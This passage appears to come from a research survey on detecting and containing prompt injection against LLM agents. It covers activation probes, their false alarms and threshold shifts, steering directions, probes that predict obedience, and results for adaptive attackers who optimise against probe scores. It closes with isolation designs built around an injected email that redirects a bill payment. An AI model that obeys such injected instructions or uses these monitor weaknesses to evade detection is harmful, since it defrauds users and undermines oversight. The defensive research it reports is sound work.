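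Kale and Vishwanath therefore tested probes on harmless cases that shared these features. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested ordinary requests to human readers, such as one to bring a laptop to a meeting. They then trained new probes after adding clean runs and look-alikes to the training data. The table gives median results for six open models.

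| | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar applications, added examples | New applications, usual training | New applications, added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Requests to people flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Successful attacks caught | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The first three rows use the probes' default threshold. The last row uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. Most of its gain for familiar applications came from a better classifier, which caught 91% even with the usual data. The added examples mainly reduced false alarms.

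When a probe flags a tool result, another model usually runs a slower check. If 1% of tool results contain attacks, the usual probe at its default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million results from familiar applications to this check, and the improved probe would send about 74,000.

Kale and Vishwanath used Dong and colleagues' method to build their usual probe, so their results also bear on the knowledge–action gap. Part of what looked like an agent's knowledge of an attack was the probe's response to formatting and timing. But the usual probe still ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, so it also detected something about the injected text.

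### When the context changes a detector's readings

A linear probe computes a score from the activations *h*,

score = w · h + b

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that in ordinary use clean text scores about −2 and injected text about 2, with the threshold at 0. If a new application shifts the activations so that every score falls by 3, injected text scores −1 and the probe misses it. If every score rises by 3, clean text scores 1 and sets off the alarm. The AUROC stays the same in both cases, because injected text still scores higher than clean text.

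The scores of Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe showed a similar downward shift in new applications. At the default threshold, it flagged only 58% of attacks written in plain text, compared with 96% in familiar applications.

A developer can try to correct for this by setting the threshold on the new application's traffic. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal results there, the improved probe caught 74% of successful attacks and the usual probe caught 87%, so the added training examples do not help in every setting. Changing the threshold does not help if the context reverses what a direction means, as happened with truth probes in some conversations.

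Yu and colleagues treated reading a signal and acting on it as separate problems. They trained probes to tell whether a command in the prompt was an instruction to follow or data to process. The probes still worked when the link between a command's role and its formatting was reversed from training, with an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Steering depended much more on context. A direction learned from simulated tool results cut attack success on similar results from 85.2% to 15.4%, but it had almost no effect on attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. A direction learned from Slack attacks cut their success rate from 34.6% to 21.2% in a larger test. So a monitor may detect injected instructions in many settings, but steering along one fixed direction works only in the setting where researchers fitted it.

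### Predicting whether the model will obey

Models ignore many injections, and a system that blocks every document containing one also blocks useful work. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore used two probes, one for whether an injection is present and one for whether the model will obey it. Both read how each attention head divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the untrusted data:

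ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

Injections were easy to detect, with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. But the detection score predicted whether the model would obey the injection with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the probe trained to predict obedience reached 0.953. This is further evidence that a signal of an injection in a model's activations is a weak predictor of which task the model will carry out.

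In one test with a weak developer prompt, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections by itself. A system that acted on detection alone would have rejected all 322 inputs. The two probes together rejected 12.4% of those inputs, and 1.6% of all attacks succeeded without being rejected.

### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks shows how it performs against attackers who don't know about it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that activation probes for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.912 on datasets left out of training. It also cites Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

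The results for probes depend on what the attacker is trying to defeat. Dong and colleagues had a model rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them, and their probes still detected these with AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. But they selected the attacks only for fooling the agent, not for evading the probe. Yu and colleagues tested steering against adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found no benefit, as the attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without steering and 27.4% with it.

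Qin and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attacker could see the probes' scores and optimise against them. In the worst of four optimised attacks, the defence caught 73.3% of successful attempts, down from 94.0% for ordinary attacks, and 24.0% of all attempts succeeded undetected, up from 0.6%. That rise came from stronger attacks and weaker detection together. Without the defence, 90% of the optimised attempts succeeded, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones. Stronger attacks alone would have raised the undetected share to only 5.4%, and weaker detection alone to about 2.7%. The other three optimised attacks failed completely, but each test used only 50 examples. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attackers.

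### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A system can also limit what the untrusted text can affect. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare this to the computer security rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable, but not both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in their inbox. One model sees only this request and writes a plan to find the bill, read the amount, and pay the electricity company already on the user's list. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount. Ordinary software checks that the result is a number below a set limit and then makes the payment.

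If the email contains an instruction to send money to someone else, the second model may follow it completely, but it can only return a number. The protection doesn't depend on whether that model retains the user's task, ranks its instructions correctly or has activations that show signs of the attack. An adaptive attacker gains little from a better-worded instruction, because the software never uses the email to decide who receives the money.

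The attacker can still change the amount on the bill from £90 to £400. The model never had the bill's amount in its weights, so asking again without the email would not expose the change. The system would need another record, such as the bill on the company's own website.

Isolation also rules out tasks whose steps depend on the text, such as "deal with the requests in this email thread". The planning model can't list the steps without reading the thread, so someone who wrote to the thread can influence the plan. For such tasks, developers must rely on ranking and detection instead, or make the agent ask the user before it pays, deletes or sends anything.
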